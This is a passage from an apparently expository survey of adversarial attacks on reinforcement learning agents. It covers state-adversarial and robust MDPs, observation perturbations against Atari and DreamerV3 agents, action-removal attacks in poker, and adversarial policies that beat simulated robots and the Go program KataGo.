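To prove this, Zhang and colleagues look at the problem from the adversary's side. In state $s$, the adversary's "action" is the state $\hat s$ that it shows. The agent's draw of an action and the world's draw of the next state then merge into one, as they did for a frozen player in a Markov game:

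$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The adversary receives a penalty for showing a state outside $B(s)$, and the penalty is so large that doing so is never worthwhile. The result is an ordinary MDP.

The standard results for MDPs now apply to the adversary. There is a single deterministic, memoryless adversary that is the worst from every starting state, and value iteration finds it.

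### Why there may be no best policy

The agent's side of the problem is much harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with a world of three states arranged in a circle, where the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 100.

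Without an adversary, the best policy moves on from state 1 and then stays in state 2 forever, which is worth 100. Suppose an adversary may show the agent any state at any time. It shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays. It shows state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so the agent moves on. The agent makes the wrong choice every time and earns 0.

The table gives the value of several policies, each against its own worst adversary. The last row is an additional calculation for the same world.

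| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

False observations cannot hurt a policy that acts the same way in every state. Only two deterministic policies do this, and the adversary can reduce the value of any other deterministic policy to 0. No deterministic policy matches the coin in all three states, so a random policy can beat every deterministic one in this limited sense. However, "always stay" earns twice as much as the coin in two of the three states.

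The second result is that a best stationary policy may not exist. A stationary policy depends only on the current observation, and to be best it must be at least as good as every other policy from every starting state.

In the example, an adversary can show the same state at every step, which forces a stationary policy to use the same action probabilities everywhere. Such a policy can then earn at most about 61 from state 1, by staying about 90% of the time. But only a policy that always stays can guarantee 100 from states 2 and 3, and it earns nothing from state 1, so no stationary policy has the best guarantee from every state.

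In an MDP or a zero-sum Markov game, one policy can be best from every starting state, because the agent can choose its behavior in each state separately. An SA-MDP may have no such policy, because the agent must choose its behavior for each observation, and the adversary can produce the same observation in several states. If the starting state is known, there is still a best stationary policy for it, but that policy may do poorly from other starting states.

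Zhang and colleagues also limit how much an adversary can take away. Let $D_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Then

$$\max_s\left[V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|r|$$

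A policy that barely changes within $B(s)$ can lose only a little, because the adversary can barely change what the agent does. The coin-tosser is the extreme case, where the distance and the loss are both 0.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. In the three-state world, $\alpha$ is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore below 100 only if the action probabilities differ by less than about half a percentage point across $B(s)$.

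Zhang and colleagues added to PPO a penalty for changes in the policy within $B(s)$, the set of observations the adversary can substitute for state $s$, and tested it on simulated robots. In the Humanoid task, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary policy's reward from 5,271 to 884, but the reward of a policy trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. In the Hopper task, a policy trained with the penalty still lost 60% of its reward.

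### Traps in a gridworld

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests an agent that has no neural network. Any failure of this kind therefore can't be blamed on neural networks, which are known to misread images after tiny changes to the pixels. The agent walks on a small grid, where it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target and −1 each time it enters a trap. Its policy is an exactly computed table with one entry per cell.

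Without interference, the agent reaches the target. The adversary can report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the agent's true cell. Zhang and colleagues solved the adversary's MDP, and the resulting adversary repeatedly led the agent into a trap and never let it reach the target. They give the agent's reward as minus infinity, which must be an undiscounted total, since with their discount factor of 0.9 the losses could total at most 10.

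The table contains no approximation error for the adversary to exploit. The policy fails because it chooses moves as if the observed position were exact, when it may be off by one cell, and because it takes the agent close to traps, where such an error is damaging. A better image-recognition network would not solve this problem, although it would help against attacks that make the network misread a picture.

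### Uncertain transitions

In a robust MDP, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a set of allowed values, called the uncertainty set, and does not change the observations. Researchers use this model when they do not know a robot's mass or the friction of the floor exactly, or when they have estimated the probabilities from limited data. How the uncertainty set is built determines what kind of game the agent is playing.

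In the simplest version, the adversary has a separate set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ for each state and action. The literature calls such sets sa-rectangular. The Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

Grand-Clément describes the equivalent turn-based game. In state $s$, the agent chooses $a$, which takes the game to an intermediate state $(s,a)$. The adversary then chooses the distribution $p$ from which the next state is drawn. Each step of the robust MDP corresponds to two steps of the game, so the game's discount factor is $\sqrt\gamma$. Because the adversary sees the agent's action before moving, the agent gains nothing by randomising, and some deterministic policy is optimal.

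In the other common version, the adversary has one set $\mathcal P_s$ for each state, and an element of the set fixes the probabilities for all actions together. These sets are called s-rectangular. The equation is now

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The adversary has to commit before it knows which action the agent will draw, so the game is simultaneous and the agent may need to randomise. The guard in the runner's game is such an adversary, since the side it covers determines the outcome of going left and of going right.

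One of Grand-Clément's examples shows the difference. From a starting state, the agent picks one of two actions, each of which can lead to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0. The agent then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$, the second with probability $1-p$, and the adversary picks any $p$ between 0 and 1.

Because a single $p$ governs both actions, the adversary cannot make both bad. An agent that always picks the first action earns nothing, since the adversary sets $p$ to 0, but an agent that chooses between the actions by tossing a coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is. If the adversary could choose the probability for each action separately, it would make both actions lead to the bad state, and tossing a coin would not help.

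Rectangular sets make the problem solvable, but they can be too pessimistic. For example, a robot has the same mass in every state, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different mass for each state, or even for each action. Without rectangularity, the adversary's choice in one state constrains its choices in others, and the simple Bellman equations above no longer apply.

### Games with a restricted second player

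The turn-taking and simultaneous games look like the Markov games in the first section, but the second player in a robust MDP is usually more restricted. It chooses its transition probabilities once and keeps them, whereas a player in a Markov game can react to everything that has happened so far.

With discounted rewards, limiting the adversary to a single choice often makes no difference. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) prove in *Beyond discounted returns* that an adversary with full memory can hurt the agent no more than one that chooses once, if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, closed and convex (meaning that it contains every mixture of its elements). Under these conditions, a discounted robust MDP has the same value as a zero-sum Markov game in which the second player's actions are the elements of the uncertainty set.

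The condition about mixtures matters. In the example with the good and bad states, suppose the adversary can set $p$ only to 0 or 1 and must then keep it fixed. An agent with memory can try one action, see where it leads, and reach the good state every time after that. The adversary can prevent this if it may choose $p$ afresh on each visit, or if it may set $p = 1/2$, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

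Discounting also matters, because an s-rectangular robust MDP may have no optimal policy when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. If an optimal policy does exist, it may have to change over time. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that with sa-rectangular uncertainty sets, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal for average reward.

Attacks that change the agent's chosen action can be modelled the same way. Replacing an action with a similar one has the same effect on the next state as replacing the original action's transition probabilities, so the adversary is again a second player who moves after the agent.

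An SA-MDP is also a zero-sum game, in which the second player's actions in state $s$ are the members of $B(s)$. But it is not a Markov game in the sense used so far, because only the second player sees the true state. So all of these "single-agent" models contain an opponent, although its allowed moves are set by a researcher rather than by the rules of a game.

The hidden state makes the greatest difference when the adversary is fixed and the agent has to respond. In a Markov game, the agent then faces an MDP, because it sees the true state. In an SA-MDP, a fixed adversary determines how likely each observation is in each state. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves that the agent faces a POMDP, where the best policy may depend on the agent's full history of observations and actions.

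The three-state world illustrates why. If the adversary always shows state 1, a stationary policy that starts in state 1 can earn at most about 61. An agent that knows it started there and remembers whether it has moved can move on once and then stay forever. This earns 100, whatever the adversary shows it.

Memory also helped the agent in the gridworld. Zhang and colleagues used a POMDP solver to find a policy with eight internal memory states, and it earned an almost perfect reward against the adversary that had led the original policy into traps. But that adversary was designed to beat the original policy and stayed fixed while the solver worked. One that could respond to the new policy might find other weaknesses.

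Memory doesn't help an agent unless it has learned to use it against false observations. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with recurrent ones, which have a memory. After normal training, the strongest attack reduced the reward in the HalfCheetah running task to −660 for the ordinary network and −886 for the recurrent one. When the policies had trained alongside an adversary that learned to perturb their observations, the recurrent network did better in all four tasks. In Walker2d, for example, it earned a reward of 3,219 under attack, compared with 2,213 for the ordinary network.

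### Attacks on observations since 2017

The experiments began before the theory. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked programs that play Atari games from the screen image. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each pixel affects the network's output and raises or lowers each pixel's value by the same small amount, whichever is more harmful.

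Others soon refined the idea, as Zhang and colleagues recount in their 2020 paper. Kos and Song used the victim's value estimates to guide the search for perturbations. Lin and colleagues attacked only some of the time steps, and also tried to lure the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. Behzadan and Munir attacked networks they could not inspect by building perturbations for a different network and relying on them to work on the victim too.

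Very small changes to an agent's observations can make its policy fail. Zhang and colleagues trained a DQN agent, which uses a neural network for Q-learning, to win every point in Pong, for the maximum score of 21. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, the agent lost every point and scored −21.

A weak attack can make a fragile policy look robust. In the Walker2d task, an ordinary PPO policy scored 4,620. Random noise, an attack based on the policy's value estimates, and an attack that changed the policy's actions as much as possible all left its score above 4,400. A fourth attack reduced the score to 914 by first training its own estimate of how good each action was, then searching for observations that would provoke a bad action.

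The worst adversary provably solves an MDP, so a more direct method is to train an adversary by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2021, and their adversary reduced HalfCheetah's reward from 7,117 to −660 by making the robot run backwards. The best earlier attack had stopped the robot, which reduced the reward to 489.

The learned adversary counts as a black-box attack in terms of knowledge, but it still needs the power to alter every observation.

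More recent attacks are designed to coordinate perturbations over time. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to generate each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and earlier perturbations. It learns from recorded attacks and gives more weight to perturbations that did more harm than usual in a given state.

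They tested it in the Atari game Breakout on four victims, each trained with a different algorithm. Without an attack, the victims scored between 356 and 427. In the white-box test, the new attack reduced their scores to between 6 and 8, while the fast gradient sign method reduced them to between 34 and 41. In the black-box test, where the attackers had to practise on a substitute policy, the victims scored between 20 and 28 under the new attack and between 118 and 130 under the fast gradient sign method.

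He and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the links between successive perturbations. The theory gives some reason to doubt this, because if the victim has no memory and the attacker sees the true state, the strongest adversary doesn't need memory either. The transformer may simply be better at finding harmful perturbations, or the history may help it infer parts of the game's state that a single input doesn't show.

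Coordinating an attack over time could matter more against a victim with a memory. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3 in *CIVA*. DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its world and carries a summary of past images from one step to the next. They argue that this summary dilutes isolated disturbances, so an attack that treats each frame separately has little lasting effect.

The attack has white-box access and works in two stages. It first calculates 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. An image consists of 12,288 numbers, but the attack keeps only the 32 directions that account for most of the variation among these perturbations. During play, it searches for the best combination of these directions in each frame and averages it with the combinations from earlier frames. It may change each number in the image by up to 24 on the 255-point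 scale.

In a simulated walking task, the agent's reward fell from 952 to 704. In Pong it fell from 21 to 3, while five earlier attacks left the agent with scores between 7 and 19. These are averages over only five episodes per attack. The attacks began at step 200 of 1,000, so the agent had already collected some reward.

To see which parts of the method mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time in the walking task.

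| Version of the attack | Loss of reward |
|---|---|
| Full method | 26.1% |
| Without averaging over time | 26.8% |
| Search over all 12,288 numbers, without averaging | 12.6% |
| 32 random directions | 6.9% |

The choice of directions accounts for most of the effect. Averaging over time made the disturbance steadier and therefore harder to notice, but no more harmful. This result counts somewhat against the explanation that isolated disturbances fail because memory dilutes them, although all the frames share the same 32 directions even without averaging.

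DreamerV3 kept a positive score in Pong under perturbations 24 times as large as those that made the DQN agent lose every point. This is what one would expect if memory helps an agent cope with false observations, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two agents differ in much more than memory and the attacks also differ.

### Removing actions

An attacker can remove one of an agent's actions before the agent chooses. Actions can also become unavailable without an attacker, for instance if a motor fails or a company withdraws a software service the agent relied on. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an adversary that picks the missing actions to do as much harm as possible.

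The victims are agents trained by self-play, mostly in versions of Leduc poker. The adversary observes everything the victim does, including the victim's private card, and can remove any of the victim's legal actions as long as at least one remains. The victim gets no information about this interference. After every 500 games of training with the reduced options, the adversary changes which actions it removes to lower the victim's reward further, and this repeats 20 to 25 times. The other player keeps all of its actions and continues to learn.

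Kujur compared the learned adversary with random removal. The table shows the average reward per hand of the victim, a DQN agent.

| Game | Victim's decision points | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 6 cards | About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| Leduc, 10 cards | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| Leduc, 20 cards | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| Leduc, 40 cards | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

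In the largest game, the victim lost 4.8 times as much per hand under learned removal as under random removal, compared with 2.2 times in the smallest. The ratio rose mostly because random removal did less damage in the larger games.

The learned adversary might have won simply by interfering more often. Kujur checked this in standard Leduc by making random removal affect the same number of decision points, about 65 on average. The victim lost 2.32 per hand under learned removal and 1.03 under random removal, so the choice of decision points matters.

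Seeing the private card helps the adversary but is not essential. The victim lost 2.30 per hand when the adversary saw everything, 1.71 when it saw only the betting and the public card, and 0.98 under random removal.

Kujur explains the targeting with a simple approximation. If the adversary forces an action at one decision point, the damage is roughly

$$\rho(h)\left[Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,a_f)\right]$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability of reaching decision point $h$, $a^*$ is the victim's best action there, and $a_f$ is the action it has to take instead. The adversary should therefore interfere where the victim often goes and where the choice matters a lot. In Kuhn poker, removing the best action at the three decision points that scored highest on this formula cost the victim more than random removal did, and also more than a learned adversary with little training.

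The effect also appears outside poker, in a pursuit game on a five-by-five grid where a player tries to reach a goal before an opponent intercepts it. The player's average reward was 0.70 with all its actions and 0.71 when it could never move up, because it learned another route. Its reward fell to −0.58 under the learned adversary, which removed different actions in different places. In a game about collecting resources, the learned adversary had a much smaller advantage over random removal, causing a loss of 0.13 compared with 0.10.

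In Kujur's comparison, removing actions did about four times as much damage as a learned adversary that altered the victim's chosen actions, given the same amount of training. The victims also did not recover when they kept training with the reduced set of actions.

This failure to recover doesn't necessarily mean the victims' policies are poor. An adversary that removes legal moves changes the rules for one side, and even a perfect player would lose reward. The losses in the table therefore include both the reward lost because moves are missing and the reward lost by playing the remaining moves badly. The reduced game in Leduc is small enough to solve exactly, so the two losses can be separated by comparing the victim's reward with the game's minimax value.

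## Threats from an opponent who acts in the same world

The attackers in the previous section could tamper with a victim's sensors, motors or surroundings, but most people who encounter a deployed program cannot. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records, but only by walking, stopping or lying down in the road. A trader can add orders to the market data that a rival's program reads, but cannot alter anyone else's orders.

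In 2019, Gleave and colleagues used similar examples to introduce the adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular victim through ordinary actions in a shared environment. The victim's observations remain accurate. The adversary wins by steering the game into states that the victim handles badly, and the rules determine which states the adversary can reach.

An adversarial policy is an approximate best response to a frozen victim, so theory already implied that every exploitable victim would have one. It did not show how hard these policies would be to find or how they would play.

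### Robots that win lying down

The first experiments used four games in a physics simulator. Each robot observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, the forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

| Game | Bodies | How a player wins | Victims attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | Humanoid | The kicker scores, or the goalkeeper prevents it | 3 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid | The runner reaches a line, or the blocker prevents it | 1 |
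| Sumo Humans | Humanoid | The player is still standing after the opponent falls | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Four-legged | The same | 4 |

Bansal and colleagues had trained the victims in earlier work by self-play against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, which turned the game into an MDP for the adversary. They then trained the adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, giving it only black-box access to the victim. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

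The attack used less than 3% of the victim's training steps, and one run took about eight hours on four processor cores. Although the attack took little computation overall, these figures leave out some of the attacker's effort, because the researchers searched through 100 combinations of training settings beforehand and reported the best of five adversaries for each victim.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker that had trained alongside the victim. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend also spent the game on the ground.

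In Sumo Humans, a player who falls over loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. The adversary in Sumo Ants did poorly.

### Why the victims fall

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victims lost because they had never seen an opponent lying on the ground and would have failed against anything unfamiliar. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the Sumo games, so the victims there could cope with strange behavior unless somebody had optimized it against them. In Kick and Defend, the same opponents won between 30% and 50% of games, so unfamiliarity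 may explain part of the result there.

The adversary might also have found an effective way to block the runner physically. To check this, the researchers replaced the runner's observation of the adversary's position with a fixed, typical starting position and left the adversary's policy unchanged.

| Blocker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blinded |
|---|---|---|
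| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The blinded runner does worse against a normal blocker but almost always beats the adversary, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner sees. The runner's body and motor skills were good enough to win, since the blinded runner ran past the adversary. An ideal decision-maker can ignore useless information and so never expects to do worse by having more of it, but this policy had not learned to ignore its opponent's posture.

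Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the blinding test in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. Their version of the original attack won about 52% of games in You Shall Not Pass, far below the 86% first reported, but blinding the runner again reduced this to about 3%. The evidence for the mechanism therefore replicated better than the win rate. The original win rate may have been higher partly because it was the best of five adversaries' results.

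Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, blinded the attacker instead. A normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1% when it could not see the runner, because it could no longer get in the way. The win rate of an adversary trained with the original method fell only from 56% to 48%. This adversary hardly needed to see the runner, which fits the idea that it wins mostly through its posture.

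Gleave and colleagues also suspected that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of their inputs. In Sumo Humans, 24 of the victim's inputs describe the opponent's joints, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants, and the attack did much better against the humanoids. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the robots' entire bodies differ between the two games and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple.

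In a final test, the researchers recorded the activations (outputs of internal units) in the victims' networks during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. They then used the model to measure the probability of the activations from games against other opponents. Activations were least probable against the adversary, but they were only slightly more probable against the random opponent, which almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. Unusual activations therefore can't be enough to defeat a victim, and the adversary has to push the network towards outputs that make the robot fall.

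### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, and a small error in a joint movement can knock a humanoid over. Go avoids both problems because its moves are discrete and, by 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They reasoned that a successful attack would suggest that many weaker systems were vulnerable too.

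KataGo combines a neural network with tree search. The network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning from a given board position. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and each "visit" adds one position to the tree. Without search, KataGo played at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimated that it became superhuman at around 128 visits per move.

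The attackers had grey-box access to KataGo's network. Their adversary was a much smaller network that started from random weights. It learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, using data only from its own turns.

The adversary also used tree search, but its search drew the opponent's moves from KataGo's network, much as the attacker of Timbers and colleagues did with its own victim. Ordinary search models the opponent as choosing whatever is worst for the searching player, according to the searcher's own network. Using KataGo's network instead lets the search find plans that would fail against a good player but work against KataGo.

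The basic version of the search modeled KataGo as playing without search. A more accurate version ran KataGo's entire search every time it predicted a reply. If KataGo used 1,000 visits, the adversary's search took about 1,000 times as much computation, so most experiments used the basic version with 600 visits per move.

A random network would almost never beat KataGo, so it would have little to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspected the same problem in chess. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversary against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, starting with old, weak ones and moving on whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, initially 50%. After the adversary reached the newest network, they increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because its training included side tasks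 such as predicting who would end up owning each point on the board.

### The passing trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of the same color form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player then scores points for their stones on the board and for empty areas surrounded only by their stones.

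Human Go players usually stop when the outcome is clear. They agree on which stones could not avoid capture, remove these "dead" stones, and count the rest. The rules in the experiment did not allow such an agreement. A computer scored the board as it stood, except that it removed stones trapped inside groups that provably could not be captured.

The first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner of the board and scattered a few weak stones through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured these stones, but it passed, apparently treating the game as won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Because the weak stones were still on the board, KataGo got no points for the empty area around them, while the adversary got points for its corner.

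This adversary was trained with about 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86.

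A human referee would have given KataGo the game, so its loss might seem like a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input to its network, and had its options for human-style scoring switched off. Its play was a mistake under the rules in force. But the rules varied during its training, and its developer, David Wu, estimated that this rule set or close variants of it made up between a few percent and 20% of the games.

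The weakness also shrank quickly when KataGo searched more. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo cut the adversary's win rate to 15%, and with 32 it was safe. When the adversary used the more accurate model of KataGo's search, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo evaluates ordinary positions.

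The adversary begins by building a small group that looks dead in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones eventually connect into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from the outside over a hundred moves or more, while KataGo, far ahead on the rest of the board, plays elsewhere. KataGo could save the ring with a move that even a human with a few months' experience might find, but it does not make that move in time. The adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

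| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing allowed? | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | No | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Yes | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Yes | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Yes | 50 | 72% |

The new adversary did just as well when KataGo was allowed to pass, so the added rule did not create the weakness. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware. The last two win rates are less precise than the others because they come from 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the last row is roughly 58% to 84%.

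The adversary's training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. Much of the adversary's computation went into running KataGo's search in the later stages of training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. To test whether the ring itself caused this misjudgment, the researchers built pairs of nearly identical positions in which changing the color of one stone could break the ring without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer of the network, and those channels behaved normally when the ring was already broken in both positions.

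Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in normal play, so self-play would have provided few opportunities to correct the mistake. The attack also needs space, since the adversary formed rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

More search protects KataGo only partly. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But an adversary trained against heavier search learned to set traps further ahead, and the average distance between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion. Search relies on the network to judge the positions where it stops, so it may not detect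 the danger until it has looked ahead nearly to the capture.

The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of these, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. A more accurate model of KataGo's replies would have corrected all five mistakes, and ten simulated visits would have been enough for two of them. The win rates in the table are therefore lower bounds on how well an opponent could do.

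All of these results concern the strongest KataGo network at the time of the main experiments. In December 2022, Wu began adding positions with rings to KataGo's training.

### Other programs and human imitators

An adversarial policy's success can depend heavily on which victim it faces. While the passing adversary was training against the newest KataGo network, its win rate against an older and weaker one fell to about 22%. An adversary that beat an early version of KataGo likewise did badly against later versions.

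The cyclic attack partly transferred to other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both playing at superhuman strength. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat programs this strong. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search was still predicting KataGo's moves.

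Humans transferred the attack much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a professional would win practically every game against any opponent. Pelrine then beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was using 100,000 visits per move. Other players used the same method against several more programs.

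Pelrine's success shows that the adversary had found a general strategy that a person could understand and adapt, rather than memorised a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network. Pelrine had no access to the networks of the server's program and had not trained against it, so an attacker may need grey-box access to only one program to attack others.

### What non-transitivity reveals

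The cyclic adversary beats KataGo but is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary even more easily. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The results are non-transitive because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. No ranking by overall skill can account for this. Under the Elo system, the adversary's 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is rated about 4,500 even with much less search, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. The adversary, which loses to novices, would therefore need a rating above 5,100.

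Any opponent that wins well over half its games against KataGo in a fair match shows that KataGo is exploitable, whether or not the results are non-transitive. The attacker may have trained a better Go player, which would not reveal any particular flaw in KataGo, or it may have found a specific mistake that KataGo makes. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it is not a better Go player and must be exploiting a specific mistake.

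Those losses would be misleading if the adversary had played badly only because its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of a human's. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but doubt that a better model of humans would have changed much, since the adversary also transferred poorly between versions of KataGo. Its style of play supports this view, because its opening moves are poor and it falls far behind before the capture.

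A non-transitive pattern of wins is weaker evidence of a flaw in a policy when the game requires players to guess. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice beats one alternative and loses to another, so losing to paper doesn't reveal a flaw specific to rock. Go doesn't require players to randomise, so a perfect player could avoid such losses. When KataGo loses to an opponent who plays at a beginner's level, it must have made an avoidable mistake.

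The robots in You Shall Not Pass move simultaneously, so the argument does not carry over directly. In this game, the blinded runner is comparable to the amateurs. It does worse than the normal runner against a normal blocker but beats the adversary 99% of the time. This shows that a good reply to the adversary was available but the normal runner failed to use it.

These results challenged the 2020 argument by Czarnecki and colleagues that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. This may still be true among programs trained in similar ways, but a program trained to beat one opponent can produce a cycle even at the superhuman level.

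### When hurting the victim and winning are different goals

The original attack maximizes the adversary's own reward. In a zero-sum game this also minimizes the victim's reward, but many video games give both players intermediate rewards, such as for collecting resources. An adversary can then increase its reward without harming the victim.

Guo and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to maximize the difference between the two players' expected rewards:

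$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\;\left[V_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)-V_\nu(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\alpha$ is the adversary's policy, $\pi_\nu$ is the frozen victim's, and $V_\alpha$ and $V_\nu$ are their expected rewards. If the game is exactly zero-sum, $V_\nu=-V_\alpha$ and the objective is $2V_\alpha$, which leads to the same policy as maximizing $V_\alpha$ alone. The attacker has to know the victim's reward at each step, which it can often work out from the score and other visible statistics.

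The change mattered most in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games and the original method won 31%. But much of this improvement may have come from ordinary competitive play rather than from confusing the victim. Blinding the victim to the adversary raised the victim's rate of wins and draws only from 2% to 24% against the new adversary, compared with a rise from 64% to 98% against the original one.

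In Sumo Ants, the new adversary exploited a flawed rule that counted a game as a draw if a player fell before touching the opponent. By jumping to the ground, it won or drew about 88% of its games, mostly by drawing, and blinding the victim made almost no difference. The victim's policy could do little to prevent these draws, so the result is more evidence of a flaw in the game than of a weakness in the victim.

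### Predicting the victim or reading its network

The Go attack gained a lot from being able to predict KataGo's moves. An attacker with only black-box access can do something similar by learning to imitate the victim. Bui and colleagues trained an imitator on the victim's past behavior while training the adversary. The adversary received the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action along with its usual observations. They also used the difference between the players' rewards as their objective.

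| Attacker's wins (%) | Normal opponent | Original attack | Reward-difference attack | Attack with imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 3 |

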